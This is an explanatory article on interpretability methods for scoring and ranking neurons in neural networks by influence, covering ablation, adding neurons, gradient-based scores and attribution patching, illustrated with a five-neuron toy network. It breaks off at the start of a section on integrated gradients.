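# Finding the most influential neurons in a neural network

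## What it means for a neuron to matter

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight learned in training, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice for the simple function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each label an image might have. The neurons between the network's input and its output layer are called hidden neurons.

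Methods for finding the most influential neurons score each hidden neuron by how much it affects the output, then rank the neurons by score. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) lists controlling the output, shrinking the network, and understanding the model scientifically as uses for knowing where a network holds information. The methods disagree, often badly, and much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "how much it affects the output".

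### Neurons in a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream for each token position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as a running sum to which every block of the model adds two outputs. One comes from an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and the other comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. The neurons are in the MLP layer.

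An MLP layer works in two steps. For neuron i, it first takes the dot product of the incoming vector x with the neuron's input weights kᵢ and applies a nonlinear function f, which gives the activation mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ). It then multiplies a second vector, vᵢ, by that activation and adds up the results over all n neurons:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Most versions also contain constant terms, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes in its formula. According to the same paper, a layer usually has four times as many neurons as x has entries. The vector vᵢ is the same for every input, and only its multiplier changes. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) uses "neuron" for the whole input-output mechanism and "activation" for the coefficient on what the neuron writes. The idea goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers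 Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats kᵢ as a key that matches some pattern in the text and vᵢ as the value stored under it.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows how one such addition affects the model's prediction of the next word. Every word w has its own vector e_w in the model. The neuron raises the probability of w if the dot product of e_w with mᵢvᵢ is positive, and lowers it if the dot product is negative. The words whose vectors have the largest dot products with a given vᵢ often have something in common. For one neuron in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The 12-layer GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, or 36,864 in all, which is too many to inspect one at a time.

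Whether single neurons are the right units to score is itself in dispute, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with five hidden neurons, a, b, c, d and e, each with an activation of 0 or 1. Its output is

y = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) + 3·(1 − ReLU(1 − c − d))

and it answers yes when y is above 4. In the first term, a + b − 1 reaches 1 only when a and b are both on, so the term adds 2 for "a AND b" and otherwise nothing. In the second term, ReLU(1 − c − d) equals 1 only when c and d are both off. Subtracting it from 1 reverses that, so the term adds 3 for "c OR d".

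| a AND b | c OR d | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 5 | yes |
| false | true | 3 | no |
| true | false | 2 | no |
| false | false | 0 | no |

Neither 2 nor 3 passes the threshold alone, so the network computes (a AND b) AND (c OR d). The two ReLU expressions are second-layer neurons, and the neurons to be ranked are a to e.

Neuron e is missing from the formula because its outgoing weight is zero. But it fires exactly when the right answer is yes, because its inputs from earlier in the network determine that answer. The input we will study turns on all five neurons, so y = 5 and the answer is yes.

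### The choices behind a claim of influence

A neuron's influence is how much it affects some output number, called the target quantity. In the example, the target could be y or the yes/no answer, and the choice changes how the losses compare. Losing "c OR d" lowers y by 3 and losing "a AND b" lowers it by 2, so the first loss is 1.5 times as large if the target is y. If the target is the answer, the two losses are equal, because either one turns yes into no.

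For a language model, possible targets include a word's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities), the difference between two logits, the probability, and whether the correct word comes first. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. An all-or-nothing target, such as whether the correct word comes first, can miss a neuron that contributes without crossing the threshold, or give all the credit to the one that happens to cross it. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but warn that it also rises when a change only lowers the wrong answer's logit. Arora and colleagues use the logit difference to study grammar. After "The parents", their target is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

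The target also determines which question the ranking answers. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues studied a photograph that an image network labelled "sports car". They ranked filters, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights at every place in the image. When the target was the "sports car" score, the two most influential filters covered a wheel and the side of the car. When the target was the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the top filter covered the hard roof.

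The baseline is the value one compares the neuron's activation with. Common choices are zero, the neuron's average over a dataset, and its value on another input. Replacing an activation with its baseline and running the rest of the network is called ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda see nothing special about zero and prefer to use a second input, which makes the comparison narrower. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts of a model that handle the difference between the two politicians, but misses the parts that make the answer a country, because those do the same thing in both sentences. Likewise, if the second input to the example network turns off only neuron a, then b, c and d already equal their baselines, so only a can show any effect, however much the answer depends on b.

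A score can describe one input or a whole dataset. When all five neurons are on, the OR stays true if either c or d is removed, but on an input that leaves c off, the OR depends on d alone. An average over many inputs combines these cases. How much this matters in practice varies. Leino and colleagues switched off neurons in a late layer of an image network, in order of influence, for five classes of image. An order computed from the whole class did nearly as well as one computed for each image separately. In language models, a score can also be specific to a token position. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions as two separate items.

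A neuron can also push the target up or down. Some components of language models consistently hurt performance, and ablating them improves it. Ranking by signed effect puts these components at the bottom of the list, though they can be at the top when ranked by absolute size. The two measures can differ even more when averaged over a dataset. If a neuron adds 1 on half the inputs and subtracts 1 on the other half, its average signed effect is zero, but its average absolute effect is 1.

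The last choice is between direct and total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains the difference with three nodes, where A feeds B both directly and through C. The total effect is how much B changes when A changes, and the direct effect is how much B changes when only the value passed along the link from A to B changes. In a transformer, the vector that a neuron writes stays in the residual stream up to the output, but every later layer also takes it as input and may react to it. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) isolates the direct effect by swapping a component's output at the end of the stream, after the later layers have run. The word scores of Geva and colleagues also describe the direct effect. For neurons in early layers, this can leave out most of what they do. In the example network, a, b, c and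 d reach y only through the two second-layer neurons, so with those held fixed, all five neurons have a direct effect of zero.

### Necessary and sufficient

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if ablating the set destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if ablating all the other neurons under test preserves the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show that neither property implies the other. If C = A AND B, each input is necessary but not sufficient, whereas if C = A OR B, each is sufficient but not necessary. The example network contains one gate of each kind. With a baseline of zero, a alone is necessary for the yes. Neither c nor d is necessary by itself, but the pair {c, d} is. The sets {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are each sufficient.

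In real models the two tests can produce very different lists. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads (the units of attention layers) both by putting a head's value from an altered prompt into the normal run and by putting its normal value into the altered run. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task, where the prompts differ by a single word. The correlation fell to 0.15 on a task about which of two people receives an object, in a mid-sized GPT-2. They attribute the disagreement to the fact that one component's effect depends on the state of the others, which applies to neurons as well as heads.

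Behaviour rarely vanishes or survives whole, so researchers measure degrees. Write m(S) for the target quantity when only the neurons in S keep their activations and all others under test sit at baseline. Following Arora and colleagues, with averages over a dataset left out,

faithfulness(S) = [m(S) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness(S) = [m(all except S) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

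Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the selected set preserves, and 1 is ideal. Completeness is the share that remains after ablating the selected set, and 0 is ideal. In the example, with y as target and zero as baseline, m(all) = 5 and m(none) = 0. The set {a, b, c} keeps y at 5, so its faithfulness is 1. Ablating it leaves d on and y at 3, so its completeness is 0.6. The set reproduces the output but misses a working part, d. Adding d to the set brings completeness to 0. Adding e changes neither number.

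"Faithfulness" and "completeness" also have other meanings. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report faithfulness as a plain gap between the full model and the selected set, so 0 is perfect. People also call a scoring method faithful when its scores match the effects of real interventions. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) uses "completeness" to mean that the scores in a layer sum to the change in the output, a property better called adding up.

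### Active, encoding, influential

A neuron is active on an input when its activation there is well away from zero. It encodes something when its activation predicts that thing, which researchers usually test with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. It is influential when changing its activation changes the target quantity. Neuron e is active on the studied input, and a probe that uses e alone would predict the right answer perfectly, yet changing e cannot change y under any baseline. Neuron a is a poor predictor by comparison, but the network cannot output yes without it. If all sixteen settings of a, b, c and d are equally common, the answer is yes in only three of the eight where a is on.

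Strong activation is weak evidence of influence. Dhamdhere and colleagues ran 100 photographs through an image-recognition network and found a correlation of only 0.07 between the activations of selected filters and the drop in the winning label's score after removing each filter. This is partly because a ReLU activation is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the neuron raises or lowers the output. Leino and colleagues built small classifiers from a few neurons of a larger network. For the class "chainsaw", the classifier built from the most influential neurons recognised 71% of the chainsaws, while the one built from the most active neurons recognised 21%.

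The difference between encoding information and influencing the output is easy to overlook, because a successful probe seems to show how the model works. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the probing work of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence alone. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions changed the prediction, although probes could recover little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the vectors at those positions, but replacing them no longer changed the prediction.

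Results on units smaller than whole vectors agree. Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 coordinates of a multilingual language model's word vectors for attributes such as tense and gender. Of their rankings, the one that gave probes the best small sets of coordinates did comparatively poorly when they altered the chosen coordinates and checked the effect on the model's predictions. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ranked single output dimensions of attention heads by how much damage removing each one caused, and again by how much its activation revealed about the type of prompt. The two rankings had the same top dimension in one of the five models.

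*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) did find some overlap between the learned features (patterns across many activations) that a truth probe weighted most and those to which the model's true/false answer was most sensitive. The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Ablating shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with about 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. A probe's list is therefore a better starting point than a random one, but most of the features on it still need testing.

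### Rankings and logical connections

A ranking sorts neurons by an influence score but doesn't show how they combine. A logical connection, such as (a AND b) AND (c OR d), specifies which combinations of neurons produce the output, without measuring how much each neuron contributes.

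## Removing a neuron, or adding it, and measuring the change

The most direct way to learn how much a neuron matters is to remove it and see how much worse the network does. An early version appeared in 1989 in Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization*, which describes how to trim small networks by cutting the units that matter least. It advises against judging a unit by the size of its outgoing weights. The effects of large weights can cancel, the units that receive them may already be near their maximum, and a unit whose activation hardly varies could give way to a constant. The paper instead defines the relevance of unit i as the network's error on its training examples without the unit, minus its error with it:

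ρᵢ = E(without i) − E(with i)

In one test, input A alone determined the right output, while inputs B and C had correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 with that output. After training, the weights from A, B and C reflected these correlations, at 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83. But the relevance of A was 5.36, while the relevance of the other inputs was close to zero. Surprisingly, a network could often lose a hidden unit and still meet its error limit without retraining.

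### What takes the neuron's place

The result of an ablation depends on the baseline, r. Let F(x) be the target quantity on input x, hᵢ(x) the activation of neuron i, and F(x; hᵢ ← r) the target quantity after the ablation. The effect of the ablation is

effectᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x; hᵢ ← r)

| Ablation | r | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | everything the activation contributes, including any part that is the same on every input |
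| Mean | [hᵢ(x₁) + … + hᵢ(x_N)] / N | the contribution of this input's departure from the neuron's average over N inputs |
| Resample | hᵢ(x′) | the part of the difference between inputs x and x′ that passes through the neuron |

In the example network, with all five neurons on, setting a to zero lowers y from 5 to 3. If all sixteen settings of a, b, c and d are equally common, a averages 0.5, and setting it to that average lowers y only to 4. Resampling, which replaces a's value with its value on another input, lowers y to 3 if a is off on that input and leaves y at 5 if a is on.

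Each of these replacements can put the network into a state that never occurred in training. Zero is an odd value for a neuron that is always strongly on, and an average can be a value that the neuron never takes. For example, neurons c and d are always 0 or 1. If both are set to 0.5, then ReLU(1 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 0 and y stays at 5, as though "c OR d" were still true. Mean-ablating the pair therefore causes no loss, while zero-ablating it causes a loss of 3. A resampled value is one that the neuron does take, but it may not fit with the other activations. Turning off neuron a while e stays on creates such a mismatch, because e is on only when the right answer is yes. This does no harm here, but in a larger network a later neuron might take both as inputs, and training would not have made its response to that combination sensible.

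It is hard to predict which baseline will do more damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that mean ablation hurt accuracy significantly more than zero ablation in image networks. This may be because ReLU units are often at exactly zero anyway. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts zero, mean and resample ablation on one scale. For a neuron whose activation separates two classes of prompt, a dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 reverses it. The dose each method gives depends on the data, so two experiments that ablate the same neuron may remove different amounts of the information it carries.

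### Single units in image networks

Morcos and colleagues made single-unit ablation a standard tool for studying deep networks. They set units to zero in three image networks with 2, 11 and 50 layers, counting a whole filter as one unit. As they removed more and more units in random order, networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. They also trained 200 networks of the same design on the same photographs. The five that did best on new photographs were less affected by removing units than the five that did worst.

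They then asked whether the units that matter most are the ones that respond to a single class, using a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that is active on only one class. The correlation between the index and the damage from removing the unit was 0.095 in the network that classified handwritten digits and −0.428 in the 11-layer network. They concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading.

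Later work narrowed that conclusion, mainly by changing the target quantity. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. As before, a unit's selectivity predicted the overall loss poorly, but it predicted the largest loss in any one class well. Removing the five units that most hurt a given class reduced accuracy on that class by about 28%, while removing random units had almost no effect.

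Removing several units at once can also give a different result from removing one. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they ablated many units together. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that single-unit ablation can show whether a trained network depends on selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them. Training networks with a penalty on selectivity tests whether they need it, and they turned out not to.

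Ablation can also show which inputs a neuron has the most effect on. Many descriptions of neurons are based on the inputs that activate them most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether those inputs account for most of a neuron's effect. They set each filter of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every image of a large test set. The 0.2% of images that activated a filter most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. The effect was more concentrated in late layers, where the top 10% accounted for 39%, but even there most of it came from images that a set of top examples would leave out.

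### A few units whose loss wrecks a language model

Removing random neurons usually does little harm to a large language model, but removing a few particular ones can destroy its ability to produce text. Researchers often measure the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 18 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 18 tokens.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added random noise to a model's input and ranked its units by how much their activations changed. They then set units to zero, starting from the top of the list, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold, which took between 3 and 45 units across 21 models. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ran a similar search on two models that describe images. Yu, Wang and colleagues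 (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting a single weight, rather than a whole neuron, could raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleted the weights listed in that paper from five models, and all five collapsed.

| Model | Removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Source |
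|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 units | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ | Qin and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 units | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ | Qin and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 units | 10.23 | 22,400 | Qin and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 units | 7.40 | 101 | Qin and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, dog photographs | 5 neurons | 2.20 | 8,820 | Lu and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP-7B, dog photographs | 3,100 neurons | 1.75 | 138 | Lu and colleagues |
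| OLMo-1B | 2 weights | 13.09 | 47,951 | Subramanian and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 1 weight | 8.08 | infinite | Subramanian and colleagues |

Most of the units in the first four rows sit at the down-projection, the step that multiplies the activations by the vectors vᵢ and adds up the results, so they are not neurons in the sense used here. When Qin and colleagues instead removed the top ten units from the earlier steps of the MLP layers, perplexity rose from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B. This damaged the models but fell far short of a collapse. A super weight is one entry in one neuron's vector vᵢ, so setting that neuron's activation to zero would also remove the weight's contribution.

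The contrast between LLaVA and InstructBLIP suggests that fragility varies widely between models of similar size. But part of the difference may come from the search method, because Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation times gradient.

Size doesn't identify the critical weights. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest down-projection weights in each of five other models, and performance hardly changed. Apple's *The Super Weight* reports that deleting thousands of other outlier weights from Llama-7B, including some larger than the super weight, did little harm. It also reports that the super weight produces one huge activation that persists through the later layers and keeps the probability of stopwords (very common words such as "the") low. Without the super weight, stopwords take probability from meaningful words. Ranking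 by damage can therefore put the same general-purpose components at the top for every task, whether recalling a capital city or writing code.

### Neurons that cover for one another

Setting each neuron of the example network to zero in turn, with all five on at the start, gives these losses in y:

| Neuron removed | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

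Neurons c and d get the same score as e, which has no connection to the output, yet removing c and d together lowers the output by 3. The scores for a and b overstate their combined effect. They add up to 4, but removing both neurons lowers the output by only 2, because removing either one already makes "a AND b" false. Computing scores that divide credit within such groups takes many more than one ablation per neuron.

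Four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B behave much like c and d. Qin and colleagues removed every subset of them and measured the model's perplexity, which started at 17.9. Removing any one unit raised it only to between 18.1 and 18.5, so each unit looks almost irrelevant when measured alone. Removing any three raised it to between 22.7 and 24.9, and removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

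In the example, d behaves the same whether c is there or not. In a transformer, later components can change their output when an earlier one is removed, so that part of the behaviour survives, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it in the language model Chinchilla 7B, where removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and that had been suggested as the reason models learn self-repair.

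In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a component P adds x to a word's logit, and a later component N responds to P by subtracting 0.7x. If removing P also stops N's response, the logit falls by only 0.3x. This correctly measures P's total effect but understates its direct contribution, which is x. The paper finds that small sets of MLP neurons behave like N. Some self-repair also comes from LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream. When a removal makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges whatever is left.

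N responds to P all the time, rather than waiting as a backup for P to fail, and removing P ends that response. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that a single deletion can't distinguish this from a component that switches on only after the damage, because both look the same at one point on the scale. Both sorts of response can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) took the small model Pythia-410M and removed, one after another, ten attention heads that retrieve information from earlier text. The backup response grew as more heads were removed, while the heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less, until their suppression had almost vanished by the tenth removal.

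*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding hidden backups by first removing a set of components known to matter, then ranking the others by how much their ablation effects have grown. In the example network, removing d raises the effect of c from 0 to 3, while the effect of e stays at 0. In GPT-2, the method recovered the backup heads that earlier research had documented for the task of naming which of two people receives an object. Its success depends on which components are removed first, though. In the example network, someone choosing them by single ablations would start with a and b. Even with a and b removed, c and d would each still compensate for the loss of the other, so both would still score 0.

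### Adding a neuron instead

The converse test adds a missing neuron and measures how much the output changes. If all five neurons of the example are off, y is 0. Turning on c alone or d alone raises y to 3, while turning on a alone or b alone leaves it at 0. This reverses the ranking from ablation, because c and d feed an OR, which needs only one input, while a and b feed an AND, which needs both.

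Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a score for language models. Let x be the residual stream just before an MLP layer adds its output, and let v be everything one neuron in that layer writes, which is its activation times its fixed vector. The neuron's score for a word w is

gain = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

where p(w | x) is the probability that w would get if the model turned x directly into a prediction, skipping all later layers. The score therefore measures a direct effect.

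Suppose the vocabulary has four words and x gives them logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first word has a probability of 3%. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these logits raises that probability to 20%, a gain of about 1.8 in log probability. A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same gain, because adding an equal amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Ranking neurons by the increase in probability itself mostly finds neurons in the last nine of Llama-7B's 32 layers, since the probability of the right word rises mainly near the end. Its log probability rises earlier and more steadily, so ranking by the gain also finds neurons several layers further back.

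Yu and Ananiadou call neurons with high gains "value neurons" because they write the answer. "Query neurons" are earlier neurons that activate the value neurons. The residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so each earlier neuron's query score is the dot product of its output with the value neuron's input weights.

In the example network, if y stands in for the log-probability, the second-layer neuron that computes "a AND b" is a value neuron with a gain of 2, and a and b are its query neurons. The other second-layer neuron, ReLU(1 − c − d), is at 0 on the studied input and has a gain of 0. Neurons c and d affect y by keeping that neuron at 0. A search for value neurons and the neurons that activate them would miss c and d, as single ablation does.

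Yu and Ananiadou compared the gain with seven other scores on sentences whose next word was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month. For each sentence, they set the ten MLP neurons with the highest scores to zero and measured the probability of the right word.

| Score used to choose ten neurons | Llama-7B | GPT2-large |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 21.5% | 7.1% |
| Gain in log-probability | 9.2% | 3.4% |
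| Gain in probability | 10.0% | 3.7% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's output alone | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Activation size × 1/rank of the word | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| 1/rank of the word | 18.1% | 5.8% |
| Length of the neuron's vector | 21.3% | 7.1% |
| Activation size × vector length | 22.6% | 8.1% |
| Activation size | 22.9% | 8.6% |

The gain ranked first in both models, narrowly ahead of the next two scores. The wide gap was between scores that depend on the word being predicted and scores that depend only on size. Removing the most active neurons even made the right word slightly more likely. All eight methods need only a single run of the model, and the comparison does not include gradient-based scores or a ranking by ablation.

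Removing more neurons had a larger effect. For each sentence, removing 300 value neurons (200 of them inside attention heads) cut the probability of the correct word by more than 99% in both models. Removing 1,000 query neurons from the shallower layers cut it by about 95%, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. Value neurons mostly promoted words related to the answer, but few query neurons had such a recognisable theme.

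The gains also show that a list of top neurons can leave out most of what the neurons contribute. For questions about languages in Llama-7B, the gains of all MLP neurons add up to 2.5, but the positive gains alone add up to 77.4. The negative gains must therefore total about −75, nearly cancelling the positive ones. The top 100 neurons contribute 6.4, which is more than the net total but only about 8% of the positive gains.

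Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, extended the gain to mixture-of-experts models. In these models each MLP layer contains many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token and weights their outputs. A neuron's output is then its activation times its vector times the router's weight for its expert, and the formula for the gain stays the same. They compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses 8 of 64 experts per layer for each token, with OLMo-7B, an ordinary model from the same laboratory. They measured how often the right answer to a factual prompt appeared among the model's top ten predictions. Removing the top 1% of MLP neurons reduced this by about 35% in the mixture-of-experts model and about 96% in the ordinary one. Removing the ten most important attention heads reduced it by under 10% and about 50%, respectively.

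During training, however, increases in importance were more concentrated in the mixture-of-experts model, where the top 1% of neurons received nearly half of them. High scores in the adding test thus accompanied smaller losses in the removal test. The two models also differ in training data and duration, so the experts may not explain the whole difference.

### The cost of testing every neuron

For each input, ablation takes one run of the intact network plus one run for each neuron removed. Ranking the 36,864 MLP neurons of the 12-layer GPT-2 on 1,000 inputs takes almost 37 million runs. Testing every pair, which would reveal cases like c and d, takes about 679 million runs for a single input. The gain score needs only one run per input and a little arithmetic for each neuron, but it ignores everything that later layers do with the neuron's output. Mozer and Smolensky already found exact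 removal too slow for their small networks, so they estimated each unit's relevance from the derivative of the error, much as today's gradient-based scores do.

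## Scores computed from gradients

With gradients, we can estimate the effect of ablating each neuron without a separate run for each one. The gradient of the target quantity with respect to an activation is the rate at which the target changes when that activation changes slightly. If the gradient is 2, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the target by about 0.02. Training also uses gradients, so standard software computes them efficiently. After one ordinary run of the network, a backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output, to compute the gradient for every activation. This takes about as long as one or two ordinary runs.

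### Activation times gradient

Let gᵢ(x) be the gradient of the target F with respect to neuron i's activation hᵢ on input x. If F followed a straight line as the activation moved from hᵢ(x) to the baseline r, the effect of the ablation would be the distance moved times the slope:

F(x) − F(x; hᵢ ← r) ≈ (hᵢ(x) − r) · gᵢ(x)

With a baseline of zero, the right-hand side is activation times gradient. For the 12-layer GPT-2 and 1,000 inputs, this estimate replaces almost 37 million runs with 1,000 ordinary runs and 1,000 backward passes.

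When all five neurons of the example network are on, small changes leave ReLU(1 − c − d) at 0, so y behaves like 2(a + b − 1) + 3. The gradient is 2 for a and b and 0 for the others. Every activation is 1, so activation times gradient gives 2, 2, 0, 0, 0. These scores equal the drops in y from zero ablation, because y changes linearly as any one neuron goes from 1 to 0. They also share the main flaw of single ablations, which is that c and d look as irrelevant as e. This happens because the unit that c and d feed is saturated, meaning that its output does not respond to small changes in its inputs.

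If the output doesn't change linearly as the neuron's activation moves to the baseline, the estimate is wrong even for a single neuron. Suppose the output is F = 10·ReLU(h − 0.9) and the neuron's activation is h = 1. Removing the neuron lowers F from 1 to 0, but activation times gradient is 10.

Adding a term for the curvature gives a better estimate. If Hᵢ is the second derivative of F with respect to hᵢ, the effect is approximately (hᵢ − r)gᵢ − ½(hᵢ − r)²Hᵢ. *Optimal Brain Damage* (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1990) introduced an early second-order method, which estimates how much a network's error would grow if one deleted a weight w. Training brings the first derivative of the error close to zero, so the estimate reduces to ½Hw², where H is the second derivative of the error with respect to w. The gradient of a word's logit with respect to a neuron need not be near zero, and the scores below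 use only first derivatives.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching applies the same estimate to a pair of inputs. The baseline is the neuron's activation on a second input x′, and the score estimates how the target would change if that activation replaced the original one:

scoreᵢ = (hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x)) · gᵢ(x)

The method needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass for each pair of inputs, however many neurons there are (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). It goes back to work on image networks. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rediscovery of "input times gradient", which dates from 2017.

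The score depends heavily on which of the two inputs the gradient is taken at. Let x turn all five neurons of the example on and x′ turn them all off. With the gradient at x, the sizes of the scores are 2, 2, 0, 0, 0. At x′, a small rise in a or b still leaves a + b − 1 below zero, while a small rise in c or d increases y at a rate of 3. With the gradient at x′, the sizes are therefore 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, the same as the results of adding one neuron at a time. This choice can easily go unnoticed. Arora and colleagues point out that, in one benchmark's code, attribution patching takes the gradient at the original input, while a supposedly similar one-step method takes it at the second input.

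In large models, the straight-line estimate can fail completely. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts about one person giving something to another, swapping the two people in the second prompt of each pair. They then compared the estimates from attribution patching with the effects of actually replacing the activations. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006. They cite earlier work that attributes similar failures in the residual stream to its large activations and to LayerNorm. However, they scored the whole output vector of an MLP layer as one unit. Replacing a whole vector changes far more than replacing a single neuron's activation, so the estimate may be more accurate for single neurons.

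### Averaging the gradient over many inputs

Leino and colleagues deal with the dependence on one input by averaging. They split the network into two parts, so that h(x) gives the activations of a layer and g turns those activations into the target quantity. A neuron's internal influence is its average gradient over a chosen distribution P of inputs:

influenceⱼ = ∫ (∂g/∂hⱼ at h(x)) · P(x) dx

If P contains a single photograph, the score is the ordinary gradient. If P contains all photographs of cats, the score shows which neurons matter to the class "cat".

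In the example, suppose that all sixteen settings of a, b, c and d are equally common. The gradients for a and b are 2 when both are on, and the gradients for c and d are 3 when both are off. Each case occurs a quarter of the time. The gradients are otherwise 0 if we count the slope at the corner of a ReLU as 0, as software usually does. The five influences are therefore 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0. Averaging brings c and d back into the ranking because some inputs leave the OR unsaturated.

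Leino and colleagues used this score to build small classifiers for classes such as "chainsaw". From a layer of 4,096 neurons in VGG16, an image network, they kept those with the most positive and most negative influence on a class and turned off the rest. The chainsaw classifier, at 71%, also beat the full network, which recognised only 14% of the chainsaws. For four other classes, the influence-based classifiers recognised 71% to 95% of the images, the activation-based ones 44% to 79%, and the full network 36% to 65%. As few as 1% of the neurons were enough to match the full network. Leino and colleagues tried many set sizes and reported the best result, which favours both kinds of small classifier over the full network.

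Internal influence can give a unit a score with the wrong sign because it doesn't multiply the gradient by the change in the unit's activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a network that turns an input x into −x and then passes −x on unchanged. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1, but the gradient at the last unit is +1.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients is a method for scoring inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph. It starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, adding up the gradient along the way. The score of pixel i is

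IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) dα

where α runs from 0 to 1 and the gradient at each moment comes from the blended image x′ + α(x − x′).

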